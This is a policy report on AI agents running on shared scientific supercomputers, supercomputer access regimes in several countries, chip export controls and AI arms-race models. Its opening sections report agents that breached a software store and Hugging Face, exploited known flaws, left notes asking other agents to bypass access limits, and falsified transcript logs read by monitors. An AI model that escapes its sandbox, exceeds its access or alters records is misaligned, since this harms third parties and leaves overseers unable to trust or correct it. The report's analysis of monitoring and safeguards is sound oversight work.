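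Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test, but they decided it could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of the software store, and they rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

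Nobody knows exactly how reliable the records are. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, by making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report when it published its own, so the two statements may be about different records. METR had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools that it says were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's report.

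### What changes when agents use a scientific machine

OpenAI's agents had instructions to hack, and the model behind most of the attack was an internal one trained to be very persistent, so the incident doesn't show that every agent with an account at Oak Ridge would attack someone. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products made such behaviour more than a hundred times rarer. That might still not be rare enough on a large machine, because a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent started the main message board.

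The early warnings are more relevant to science, because they came from ordinary work. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents that it couldn't open, so it tried to break through the software store to reach them. On 12 May another agent needed a protein database that wasn't available, and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Missing files and broken links are common on scientific computers, where an agent may run all night before anyone checks on it.

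Agents on a shared machine also have many places to exchange messages, because users' jobs share storage, network equipment and often a collection of installed software. If one agent can write to a folder and another can read it, they can communicate without breaking into anything. At about 260 long tasks per node, the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board would fit on five of Lux's 500 or so nodes, and a job of that size would attract no attention.

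Scientific machines can also be slow to update. On 19 July some of OpenAI's agents used an already public flaw to take control of the computer they were running on. A centre can protect itself against such flaws by installing the latest software, but Davenport notes that clearing a supercomputer of running jobs first can take a week or more. Bath updated its machine only about once a year.

An AI agent normally works through the account of the researcher who started it, so the centre's records show the researcher's name even when the agent acted. Oak Ridge bans attempts to bypass its access controls, and could close the account if an agent made one. Closing the account is a sensible penalty for carelessness, but it does little to deter the agent, and the researcher may have asked only for a protein database without intending any bypass.

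### Safeguards and what they would cost

A centre could require a team to test its model before a large run. This would have helped with the virus team, whose finished model nobody has to examine under Oak Ridge's present rules. The test would need to measure what the model can do without its refusals, since removing them takes so little computing time. The team would also have to repeat the test after training, when the abilities that matter have appeared.

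An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 is a possible template for the government. It asks developers to let the government test their strongest models for up to 30 days before giving other partners access. The scheme is voluntary, and cheap open-weight models currently fall outside it, according to R&D World. Scientists can't read the details because the White House finished them in August without publishing them, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

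Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends some of this secrecy because the tests may reveal cyber methods that the government wants to keep to itself. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, but a university team at least needs to know which models require a test and what counts as failing. It would also want an impartial examiner. The Commerce Department's centre for AI standards is formally independent, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there have recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

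Even a quick test would cause some delay. A 30-day wait would be awkward for a project with an ALCC award, which can lose a quarter of its remaining computing time if it starts slowly. The burden would be much lighter if the test applied only to teams that train large general models or work in a hazardous field, because most Frontier users do neither.

Another safeguard is to give each agent its own identity, which is linked to a responsible person, expires on a set date and allows access only to the files the agent needs. At OpenAI, many jobs used the same login for the software store, which made it harder to separate one agent's actions from another's. Separate identities would let a centre shut down one agent without stopping a whole project. They wouldn't have prevented the July attack, because agents found ways into the rebuilt store after OpenAI had withdrawn the shared login. Researchers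 would mostly face extra paperwork, unless the centre checked every agent the way it checks people. A team may start a thousand agents in an afternoon and can't wait 15 days for each one to be approved.

In 2020, intruders at European centres left behind what was probably a tool for altering logs, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents tried to falsify theirs. If a separate body receives a copy of each log entry as the machine writes it, neither an intruder nor a laboratory trying to avoid embarrassment can change that copy later. The copies won't help if the original entry is false, so the machine has to record what a command did as well as what the agent typed.

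Storing the text would cost very little. If Lux ran 130,000 tasks at once and produced 3.6 million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, a year of text would take up some 450 terabytes, less than a thousandth of the Orion file system. Most of the expense is in reading it. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to study some 1,300 transcripts and the message board, and to run experiments. According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators to be able to interview staff and rerun the models involved, so that an inquiry can be thorough.

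The larger problem for open science is privacy, because the logs would contain unpublished ideas and, on the paid half of Lux, trade secrets. The separate body could keep the logs encrypted and open them only after an incident, but that would be too late to prevent it, so some automatic monitoring would still have to run at the centre. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It says this with hindsight, knowing the details of the attack, and a day's notice would be useful only if the people on duty were prepared to stop the job, which they weren't in June.

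Finally, a centre could widen access in stages. A new project's agents might begin on a few nodes, without internet access, and get more of both once their logs showed no problems. This would limit the damage from an early mistake, and many teams already test their software on a small scale first. But a three-month trial would take up a third of a small Genesis award and only a twentieth of a company's five-year project on Lux. The delay would be fairer if it depended on what the agents could access. A team whose agents only read public data and write to one folder could start at once, while a team that wanted its agents to use the internet would have to wait.

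## How other countries control access to their machines

American open-science laboratories judge a project mainly by its science and a foreign user partly by nationality. Other countries set different limits. If the university virus team applied for time in the European Union, its eligibility would depend first on where its members work rather than their nationality. In Britain or Japan, the team would need a call for proposals that suited it. In China, it would have to deal with an individual centre whose rules are hard for outsiders to learn.

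| System | Who owns the machines | Who allocates time | Military work | Companies | Foreign users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US open-science machines | Department of Energy | Department officials, laboratories and expert reviewers | Unclassified only; no weapons of mass destruction | Pay to keep results private; half of Lux is for sale | Five countries barred at Oak Ridge; extra checks for others, such as China |
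| EuroHPC supercomputers | EuroHPC alone or with its partners | Expert review for the EU's share; host countries for the rest | "Civilian" focus removed in 2026; direct access for defence | Paid use limited to 20% of the EU's share; free for many small firms | Must be based in the EU or an associated country, with exceptions |
| EU AI gigafactories (planned) | Mostly private consortia | Consortia, with EU rules for the EU's share | Special rules for security projects | Companies provide most of the money | Limits can depend on who controls a company |
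| UK AI Research Resource | Publicly funded, run by universities | Government and its research funding agency | Research and innovation; nuclear weapons work has its own machines | Free time for selected smaller firms | Projects generally led from the UK |
| Japan's Fugaku | RIKEN, a public research institute | Mostly a separate allocation body | Traditionally peaceful purposes only | Pay to keep results private | Some access from abroad, subject to export controls |
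| China's national centres | National and local government bodies | Individual centres | Alleged by the United States | Centres sell computing time | Unclear |

### Europe's jointly owned machines

The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together through a legal body called the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. By January 2026 it had bought 12, including Europe's first two exascale systems, JUPITER in Germany and Alice Recoque in France (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The host countries run the machines.

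JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 for AI work. This gives it more than twice Lux's capacity. Running at 35 percent of its peak FP8 speed, the whole machine could finish a training run of GPT-4's estimated size in about two weeks and one of Grok 4's estimated size in 11 months.

The EU and the host countries share control of that computing time. The original 2021 regulation on EUR-Lex gives the EU a share proportional to what it paid, up to 50 percent on the largest machines and 35 percent on mid-range ones. The host country, or the group of countries that helped pay for the machine, gets the rest and distributes it under its own rules. A German team that fails to get time from the EU's share of JUPITER can therefore still apply for time from Germany's share.

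A committee of scientists and engineers ranks proposals for regular access to the EU's share by their scientific and technical excellence, according to EuroHPC JU. AI projects also have their own calls. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), which covers large language models, had six deadlines in 2026. The virus team would fit this call well.

The regulation's articles on access do not list any forbidden uses. A ban on designing a biological weapon, like the one in Oak Ridge's policy, would have to come from EuroHPC's detailed access rules, the host centre or national law. The EU's AI Act adds safety duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which a run on all of JUPITER could pass in about a week. But the virus team's training run would be about 300 times smaller than that threshold, and the Act exempts models made solely for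 scientific research.

### Civilian and defence use

The 2021 regulation required the use of EuroHPC machines to "focus on civilian applications". The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), in force since 20 January, replaced the paragraph containing that phrase with one that omits it. The new text still gives priority to research, public services and innovation by smaller companies.

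This changes less than it may seem, because the old rule already required EuroHPC's director to grant direct access when the EU requested it for cases it considered essential to its security and defence. That provision remains, and it bypasses the usual scientific review, so a defence project with political support could get computing time faster than an academic one.

The EU's intentions have changed, though. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2025), adopted a month earlier to encourage defence investment, added support for "dual-use" projects, which have both civilian and military applications, to a programme that helps fund EuroHPC. Its preamble also calls for AI gigafactories, the EU's planned next generation of AI machines, to become key infrastructure for AI in defence. The preamble creates no right to computing time, but officials who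 write the access rules will probably take it seriously.

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, is still reserved for civilian work, apart from specific exceptions for innovative companies. A university with a Horizon grant can't turn its project into missile research just because EuroHPC has changed its own rule.

### Companies and foreigners on EuroHPC machines

The 2021 regulation limits paid commercial use, charged at market prices, to 20 percent of the EU's share. On JUPITER that is at most a tenth of the machine, compared with half of Lux. A tenth of JUPITER could still do about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in a year, roughly half of what all the paid time on Lux could do.

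The cap also does not cover small and medium-sized enterprises, which can use the EU's share free of charge for private innovation. Unlike other free users, they are exempt from the open-science duty, so a start-up could train a model at public expense and keep the weights to itself. American laboratories usually require users to publish their results in exchange for free computing time, so Europe is more generous to companies in this respect.

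The EU is deliberately generous with access to its supercomputers. In 2024 it added "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with help for people who want to train AI models. EuroHPC JU (2024) listed start-ups and small firms among their main users. By January 2026, EuroHPC was overseeing 19 AI factories.

Eligibility for the EU's share depends on where a user lives or works. A Chinese researcher at a Dutch university qualifies under the regulation, but EU citizenship alone normally isn't enough. Users in countries associated with certain EU programmes qualify too, and EuroHPC's board can admit others if it considers this in the EU's interest. But the centres that run the machines may add their own restrictions, according to Cineca's *EuroHPC Projects*, and national export-control law still applies.

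This test is simple, but it reveals little about who controls a company. An American firm's Irish subsidiary, for example, is "established" in the EU. The December 2025 law allows officials to exclude foreign-controlled companies, for security reasons, from particular dual-use projects and from the computing capacity those projects pay for.

### The planned gigafactories

The Council of the European Union says that existing AI factories are suited mainly to training "middle-range" models and that the next generation will need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the largest existing factory. Based on JUPITER, that means roughly 70,000 to 100,000 chips, about the number planned for Solstice at Argonne.

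Private consortia will pay for most of each gigafactory. The EU can cover up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match its contribution. Computing time is divided in proportion to funding. If the EU and the countries each contribute 17 percent, they get 34 percent of the time between them and the consortium gets 66 percent. On a machine with 90,000 chips, the EU would have the equivalent of about 15,000, which is more than its half of JUPITER but far too few to match a leading company's training run.

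The EU has tried to keep some control over the private share. An EU-based organisation under European control must represent the consortium. A public body must approve any access agreement with a foreign entity that might threaten the EU's strategic interests, and any change in the gigafactory's ownership or purpose that matters to those interests. Chip suppliers such as Nvidia could join a consortium under stricter conflict-of-interest rules. Lux has no comparable public rule for AMD.

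These powers mostly concern who owns and uses a gigafactory. The regulation doesn't require anyone to check what a model could do before a customer trains it. It also encourages openness by letting the EU give free computing time to projects that build advanced open models, if they make them widely available to European public authorities, scientists and businesses. That would help Europeans who can't afford a private model, but nobody could recall the weights if a model turned out to be dangerous.

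Much depends on rules for security projects that EuroHPC's board still has to set, and on the hosting agreement that each gigafactory needs but doesn't yet have. EuroHPC JU originally planned to open the gigafactory competition in February 2026 or later. *CfT AIGF Tender Specifications V1* (2026) suggests that the competition had reached the tender stage by August.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

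Britain's AI Research Resource is a national service built specifically for AI. It began with two machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at Cambridge. Isambard-AI, which opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448 of the same Nvidia chips as JUPITER and about half of Lux's AI capacity. The government paid for Isambard-AI, and the university runs it.

The UK's science and technology ministry sets the priorities, and UK Research and Innovation, the public funding agency, runs many of the calls for proposals. Its entry-level "Gateway" route offered up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months. At 35 percent of peak FP8 speed, that allocation provides about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, close to what the virus team needs for its 100-billion-parameter model.

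Ministers can also reserve time for national goals. When the government expanded the project in November 2023, it promised its new AI safety body, now the AI Security Institute, priority access. The institute tests leading models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The promise gives government testers computing power of their own, but doesn't require other users of Isambard-AI to have their models tested. The United States has no equivalent arrangement on Frontier or Lux.

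Britain's service is for research and innovation, and the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs the country's warheads, has separate supercomputers. The service could still be used for unclassified work with military value. Start-ups can compete for free computing time, usually in calls aimed at British organisations, but Britain has no arrangement like the sale of half of Lux.

Foreign researchers who come to the UK to work in certain sensitive subjects may need government clearance under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and some other countries are exempt. Because the scheme is part of the immigration system, it is a poor check on someone who logs in from abroad. The project's leader and the computing centre have to deal with that risk.

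### Fugaku and its successor

Japan's best-known supercomputer, Fugaku, is in Kobe and belongs to RIKEN, a public research institute. A separate organisation, RIST, handles most applications from outside users through HPCI, a national network of computing centres. This makes it harder for RIKEN to favour its own scientists. The government also reserves some computing time for its own priorities.

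HPCI has traditionally limited projects to peaceful purposes. This restriction is broader than Oak Ridge's ban on weapons of mass destruction, but also vaguer. A study of air flow could help design an airliner or a missile, and reviewers must rely largely on the purpose the applicant gives. Companies can use Fugaku for free if they report their results, or pay to keep them confidential.

Researchers abroad can apply for some kinds of project. Japan's export-control law covers both goods and technology that they receive over a network. Since May 2022 it has also covered some residents of Japan who are under strong foreign influence, such as those with an employment contract with a foreign government. Officials applying this rule consider a person's obligations, which may be a better indicator of risk than birthplace.

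Fugaku's limits for AI are mostly technical, since it has nearly 159,000 CPUs but no GPUs. In 2024 a Japanese team released Fugaku-LLM, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 380 billion tokens. That works out to about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 0.15 percent of GPT-4's estimated compute. RIKEN's planned successor, FugakuNEXT, will add Nvidia GPUs and is due around 2030. Unless Japan changes its access policy before then, rules written for physicists will apply to a machine that can train much larger models.

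### China's national centres

China has national supercomputing centres in about a dozen cities, including Tianjin, Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Wuxi. National and local governments fund them, often jointly with the university that runs the centre. The centres serve scientists and sell computing time to companies. Since 2024, a state-backed platform has linked several centres so that customers can buy time online. Military and commercial customers might therefore share a building or even a machine, although this alone doesn't show that they do.

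The evidence for military links varies in strength. The National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese armed forces, designed the Tianhe supercomputers in Tianjin and Guangzhou, but it is much less certain what the machines have run. The US Commerce Department said in 2015 that it believed two Tianhe machines were used in work on nuclear explosives, but did not publish its evidence. In 2021 the Washington Post reported that a military aerodynamics centre had used a supercomputer with Chinese-designed Phytium chips to simulate hypersonic missiles. A hacker's supposed missile files from Tianjin would be more direct evidence, but nobody has confirmed that they are genuine.

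The American claims are plausible, because the United States uses its own supercomputers for the same purposes, but they come from a rival government that was justifying trade restrictions. Even if correct, they don't show how much of a centre's time goes to weapons work.

China also became more secretive about how fast its supercomputers were. It had more than 220 of the systems on the TOP500 list in late 2019 and only 47 in June 2025. Its centres stopped submitting their most powerful new machines, and outside experts estimated that at least two had passed one exaflop by 2021. The best evidence came from Chinese scientists, who published research done on one of them, the Sunway machine often called OceanLight, and won a major supercomputing prize with it.

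China's government has not fully explained the silence in public. Jack Dongarra, one of the TOP500's founders, has linked it to American sanctions. A high ranking would attract attention and might show American officials which suppliers to target next. The timing fits this explanation, but it would also fit a general increase in secrecy about strategic technology.

China ended its silence about one machine in June 2026, when LineShine took first place on the list. Its owners may have thought they had little left to lose from new restrictions. But China may still not report its other large machines, so the list can't show how many it has.

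### How the United States restricts these machines

The main American tool is the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations. Suppliers need a licence to send these organisations American goods, software or technology, and officials normally refuse licences for most of the supercomputing entries.

The department has added Chinese supercomputing organisations to the list in three main rounds. In February 2015 it added the defence university and the centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. In June 2019 it added the manufacturer Sugon, three companies linked to the chip designer Hygon, and a computing institute in Wuxi that it said belonged to the military. In April 2021 it added Phytium, two other chip organisations, and the centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, which it accused of supporting military modernisation or weapons of mass destruction.

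A buyer can get around a list of names by setting up a new company, so in October 2022 the department added a rule based on the machine. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a controlled item is for a supercomputer in China, whoever owns it. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. Equipment six and a half feet high covering 6,400 square feet of floor would fill about that volume.

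The threshold is rather low for modern hardware. About 1,300 of Lux's GPUs, a third of its total, would reach it. The rule also covers many foreign-made products that rely on American technology, so a Chinese designer can't easily avoid it by ordering chips from a factory in Taiwan.

Separate rules cover AI chips, wherever in China they are going. Since October 2023 the main measure has been "total processing performance":

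performance score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its score is about 15,800, more than three times the basic limit of 4,800. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay below the limit. The US government restricted the H20 too in April 2025, then agreed to license it a few months later.

In January 2026 the department relaxed its policy for stronger chips. It began to consider applications case by case, rather than presume refusal, for chips that scored below 21,000 and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, but Lux's GPUs, which score about 40,000, and Nvidia's Rubin, which scores about 140,000, do not. Sales came with conditions, including independent testing in the United States and a limit on the volume sold to China. The change left the listed supercomputing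 centres on the Entity List, so a Chinese internet company had a much better chance of buying an H200 than the centre in Wuxi.

### Whether the controls slowed China

The 2015 restrictions caused at least one clear delay. The defence university had planned to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, with Intel processors, but the American government refused a licence. The university's engineers used a Chinese accelerator, Matrix-2000, instead, and the upgrade was about two years late.

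Sanctions probably brought more money and customers to China's existing plan for supercomputer chips, although they are often credited with creating those chips. Sunway TaihuLight, which uses Chinese processors, became the world's fastest machine in June 2016, only 16 months after the first sanctions listings. Designing a processor and building a machine around it usually takes much longer, so the project must have begun before the listings.

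Ten years later, LineShine is about a fifth faster than El Capitan on the TOP500's FP64 test. Its builders needed a licence to buy the most suitable American chips legally and had little prospect of getting one, so they probably relied on Chinese processors. The controls clearly failed to keep China behind in simulation, the use that worried American officials in 2015. They may have delayed China's machines or made them more expensive or less efficient, but a speed ranking can't show by how much.

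Pilz and colleagues found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the AI computing power in their dataset, and China had about 15 percent. Some of this gap comes from differences in spending and from hidden Chinese machines missing from the data, but there is direct evidence that access to chips also matters. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

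Export controls probably limit AI more than supercomputers because AI needs so many chips. A government can build one prestigious supercomputer with expensive domestic processors, even if many of the chips its factories make are defective. Supplying hundreds of thousands of AI chips a year is much harder, particularly when the United States also restricts chipmaking equipment and fast memory. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, so his figure may be too low.

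Chinese suppliers have still gained from the shortage. China's government has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips even when Washington allowed it, which gives Huawei customers who might otherwise have chosen Nvidia's better chips. But not all of Huawei's chips have been made entirely in China. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found that a Huawei AI chip contained silicon made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which American rules were supposed to prevent from supplying Huawei.

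## Whether leading AI on state machines speeds an arms race

The United States restricts chip sales partly to hold back China's military computing, and China has responded by making more of its own chips. Exchanges like this are typical of an arms race, in which rival states keep adding to or improving their weapons because each fears what the other is doing. If two governments would have bought the same supercomputers anyway, to forecast the weather or help their industries, they aren't racing, however fast the machines improve. Evidence that AI on state machines speeds an arms race therefore has to include a decision that one government made because of the other's machines.

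### How defensive work can look like a threat

Political scientists explain many arms races with the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. A state that fears attack strengthens its defences. Its rival can't see inside the programme or be sure of its purpose, so it arms too, and the first state concludes it was right to be afraid. Both can end up spending more and feeling less safe, even if neither wanted a war.

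In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and they planned a large force of their own. In 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union eventually built an even larger force.

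Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending. AI models meet the first condition, since a model like Mythos can find software flaws for defenders and attackers alike. It is less certain that AI makes attacking easier than defending, because a defender who has the model first can fix the flaws before attackers find them.

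Secret AI work at a weapons laboratory fits this pattern well. A Chinese intelligence officer can read that Los Alamos has OpenAI's o3 on a secret network and wants to speed up every phase of weapons work. The officer can't find out whether staff mostly use o3 to summarise reports on ageing plutonium or to design a new warhead, and if cautious, will assume they are designing a warhead. American officials have the same problem with China, as their 2015 accusation about the Tianhe supercomputers shows.

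That accusation led to American sanctions, which pushed China towards its own chips and probably towards greater secrecy. This is the clearest case in this field of one country's move prompting a response from another. But both countries' decisions concerned computers for simulation, and came years before anyone put a leading AI model on one.

There is no comparable evidence yet for AI models. The Pentagon's estimates of China's nuclear stockpile rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads in 2024, before OpenAI's model weights reached Los Alamos. Chinese planners already knew that Los Alamos designs warheads and took that threat seriously, so a chatbot there adds only a little to it. They could become more worried if they came to believe that AI was producing new kinds of weapons.

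### A mathematical model of a race

A race can be dangerous even if nobody uses the resulting weapons, because competitors may skip safety work to save time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this temptation, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and each decides how much safety to give up for speed.

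| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of teams | 2 or more |
| c | A team's capability, drawn at random | 0 to μ |
| μ | How much capability matters compared with taking risks | Above 0 |
| s | The level of safety a team chooses | 0 (none) to 1 (complete) |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success | 0 to 1 |

The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1, a team would think a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

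Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, their enmity is 0.6, and both know all these numbers. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.2. Its rival can then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, for an expected value of almost 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to the rival, so the rival prefers to take the risk.

The leader therefore has to cut its own safety until the rival has nothing to gain. At a safety level of 0.5, the leader's score is 0.3, and the rival would have to go below 0.2 to beat it. That is worth less than 0.2 to the rival, while staying behind is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The leader wins, with a 50 percent chance of disaster. In general, when the teams know one another's capabilities:

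leader's safety = capability gap ÷ enmity (at most 1)

If enmity in the example rose to 1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.3 and the risk would rise to 70 percent. If enmity fell to 0.3, the leader could maintain complete safety. A smaller lead also raises the risk. With enmity back at 0.6 and a lead of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the risk would be 83 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk over all possible capabilities. With μ at 1, they produce these results:

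| What teams know | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely, and in most cases so do more teams. But adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk of disaster from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

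Surprisingly, teams are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team then can't tell whether it needs to take risks to win, and if it was going to win anyway, cutting safety only makes its own success less likely. But when everyone knows the race is close, the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead.

The security dilemma, in which ignorance causes the danger, is mainly about ignorance of a rival's intentions. In the model, enmity stays the same whatever the teams learn, so the two conflict less than they seem to. An inspection that proved a rival's work was harmless could reduce enmity and make both sides safer, but one that revealed only that the rival was three months behind might make the leader hurry.

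### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge some of the model's simplifications. Real teams know one another's abilities only roughly, dislike some rivals more than others and can change course during the race. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and safety work only slows a team down. Readers in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* suggested adding a government regulator and noted that developers may need some safety just to make a product that works, since an AI that ignores instructions is hard to sell.

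The model also leaves out theft, which could close a capability gap quickly, and it assumes a single finish line. Countries may instead gain military advantages from AI gradually, so a government that falls behind this year could still catch up. That would weaken the pressure to risk everything on one run.

The race model is of very little use as a forecast, and its percentages depend on numbers that nobody can measure for the United States and China. It is more useful for examining how a state machine changes the race. Installing o3 at Los Alamos did not add a team, because OpenAI had already built o3, but it may have raised enmity. A government that used Solstice to train its own leading model would add a team, unless it persuaded existing teams to merge.

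Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A gap that small is a reason for concern because, in the model, the leader gives up the most safety when its lead is narrow and both sides know it.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to be the first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or beats people at every mental task. The government would give multiyear contracts to AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the project's suppliers its highest priority rating.

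The main argument for such a project is the danger of coming second. If general AI gave its owner much better weapons, cyberattacks and intelligence, a government that trailed an authoritarian rival by a year might never recover. Companies may also protect their model weights less well than a state would, because they suffer only part of the harm from a theft. A government can provide guarded sites, classified data and fast permits for power plants, and it can pay for security that brings in no customers.

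The original Manhattan Project is a mixed precedent. It produced a bomb in about three years, but its scientists were racing a German programme that was far behind, and the project continued after Allied investigators discovered this in late 1944. Secrecy also failed to protect the American lead for long, since Soviet spies obtained details of the design and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A secret AI project could repeat both mistakes by racing a rival that isn't close and then losing its model weights to that rival.

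The Commission gave little public evidence that China was running a crash programme for general AI. China's main published policy since then, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, focuses on spreading AI through factories, public services and scientific research. China does train large models at state laboratories. In 2021, for example, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen worked with Huawei on PanGu-α, a 200-billion-parameter model that was among the largest language models of its time. China could also have a secret project, but that possibility alone is not enough evidence to justify a plan to outrun one.

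The Genesis Mission invokes the Manhattan Project, but so far it is much more a science programme than a race to general AI. The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money, on one weapon, while Genesis has pledges of about $7.5 billion, partly in computing credits, for almost 300 projects. However, the order that created Genesis describes a race for global dominance in AI. A foreign government could reasonably take that at face value, and it gives China a reason to prepare for something larger than the current programme.

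### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They argued that China would try to disrupt an American project to build an AI that could dominate it, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese project.

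"Superintelligence Strategy" uses the term "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, for a standoff in which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. A state might begin with spying, move on to hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and finally bomb the data centre. If every government expects this, none has much reason to start such a bid. The argument is attractive mainly because it requires very little trust. Leaders who would never sign a treaty might still hold back if they expected to lose a $50 billion data centre.

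Critics, including Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, have questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a training run for a dangerous AI looks much like one for a better office assistant. Sabotage would also have to come before the rival had attacked anyone, and the saboteur could never be sure it had worked, because the rival might have a copy of the weights elsewhere.

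A rival would also have little time to sabotage a training run. On the earlier estimates of peak speed and efficiency, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in six days. Unless a rival had planted the means to stop such a run in advance, it would have less than a week to notice the run, decide that it was dangerous and stop it. Governments that rely on sabotage would therefore want permanent access to each other's data centres, and each would probably treat any intrusion it discovered as hostile.

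State machines make this worse because if China tried to disrupt the model at Los Alamos, American officials might think it was attacking the nuclear arsenal. Officials could also mistake an accident for sabotage. After Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI took four days to link it to its own agents. A government that expected sabotage might have blamed another country by then.

Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, wrote in an essay on 22 November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, preventing one country from dominating the other would still leave the risk of people losing control of AI.

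### An allied project with inspections

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes managing the race with institutions modelled on those for nuclear energy. Countries would first regulate large training runs at home. Developers would notify the government before a run above 10²⁶ FLOP, protect the model's weights, let auditors check their data centres and have the finished model tested. An International AI Agency would then monitor the national systems, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material, and share the benefits of AI with its members.

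A "Secure Chips Agreement" would give countries an incentive to regulate, because those without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. Finally, the United States, its allies and the companies could train leading models together at secure sites. They would start with a pilot project, absorb the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that a joint project would be more legitimate, more secure and less threatening than one run by a single company or country.

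In the race model, this plan would reduce the number of teams and, if it worked, the enmity between them. It also suits the AI chip industry because so few companies supply it. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

China and others outside the partnership could easily see it as a military alliance, at least until the last stage, because an American-led group would be pooling its AI and controlling the supply of chips. The incentive also weakens as China makes its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, though he thought its own were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

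Existing public machines are far too small for the joint project. Belfield expects that the largest training runs could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Solstice would need about ten years to complete a run that size at 35 percent of its peak FP8 speed.

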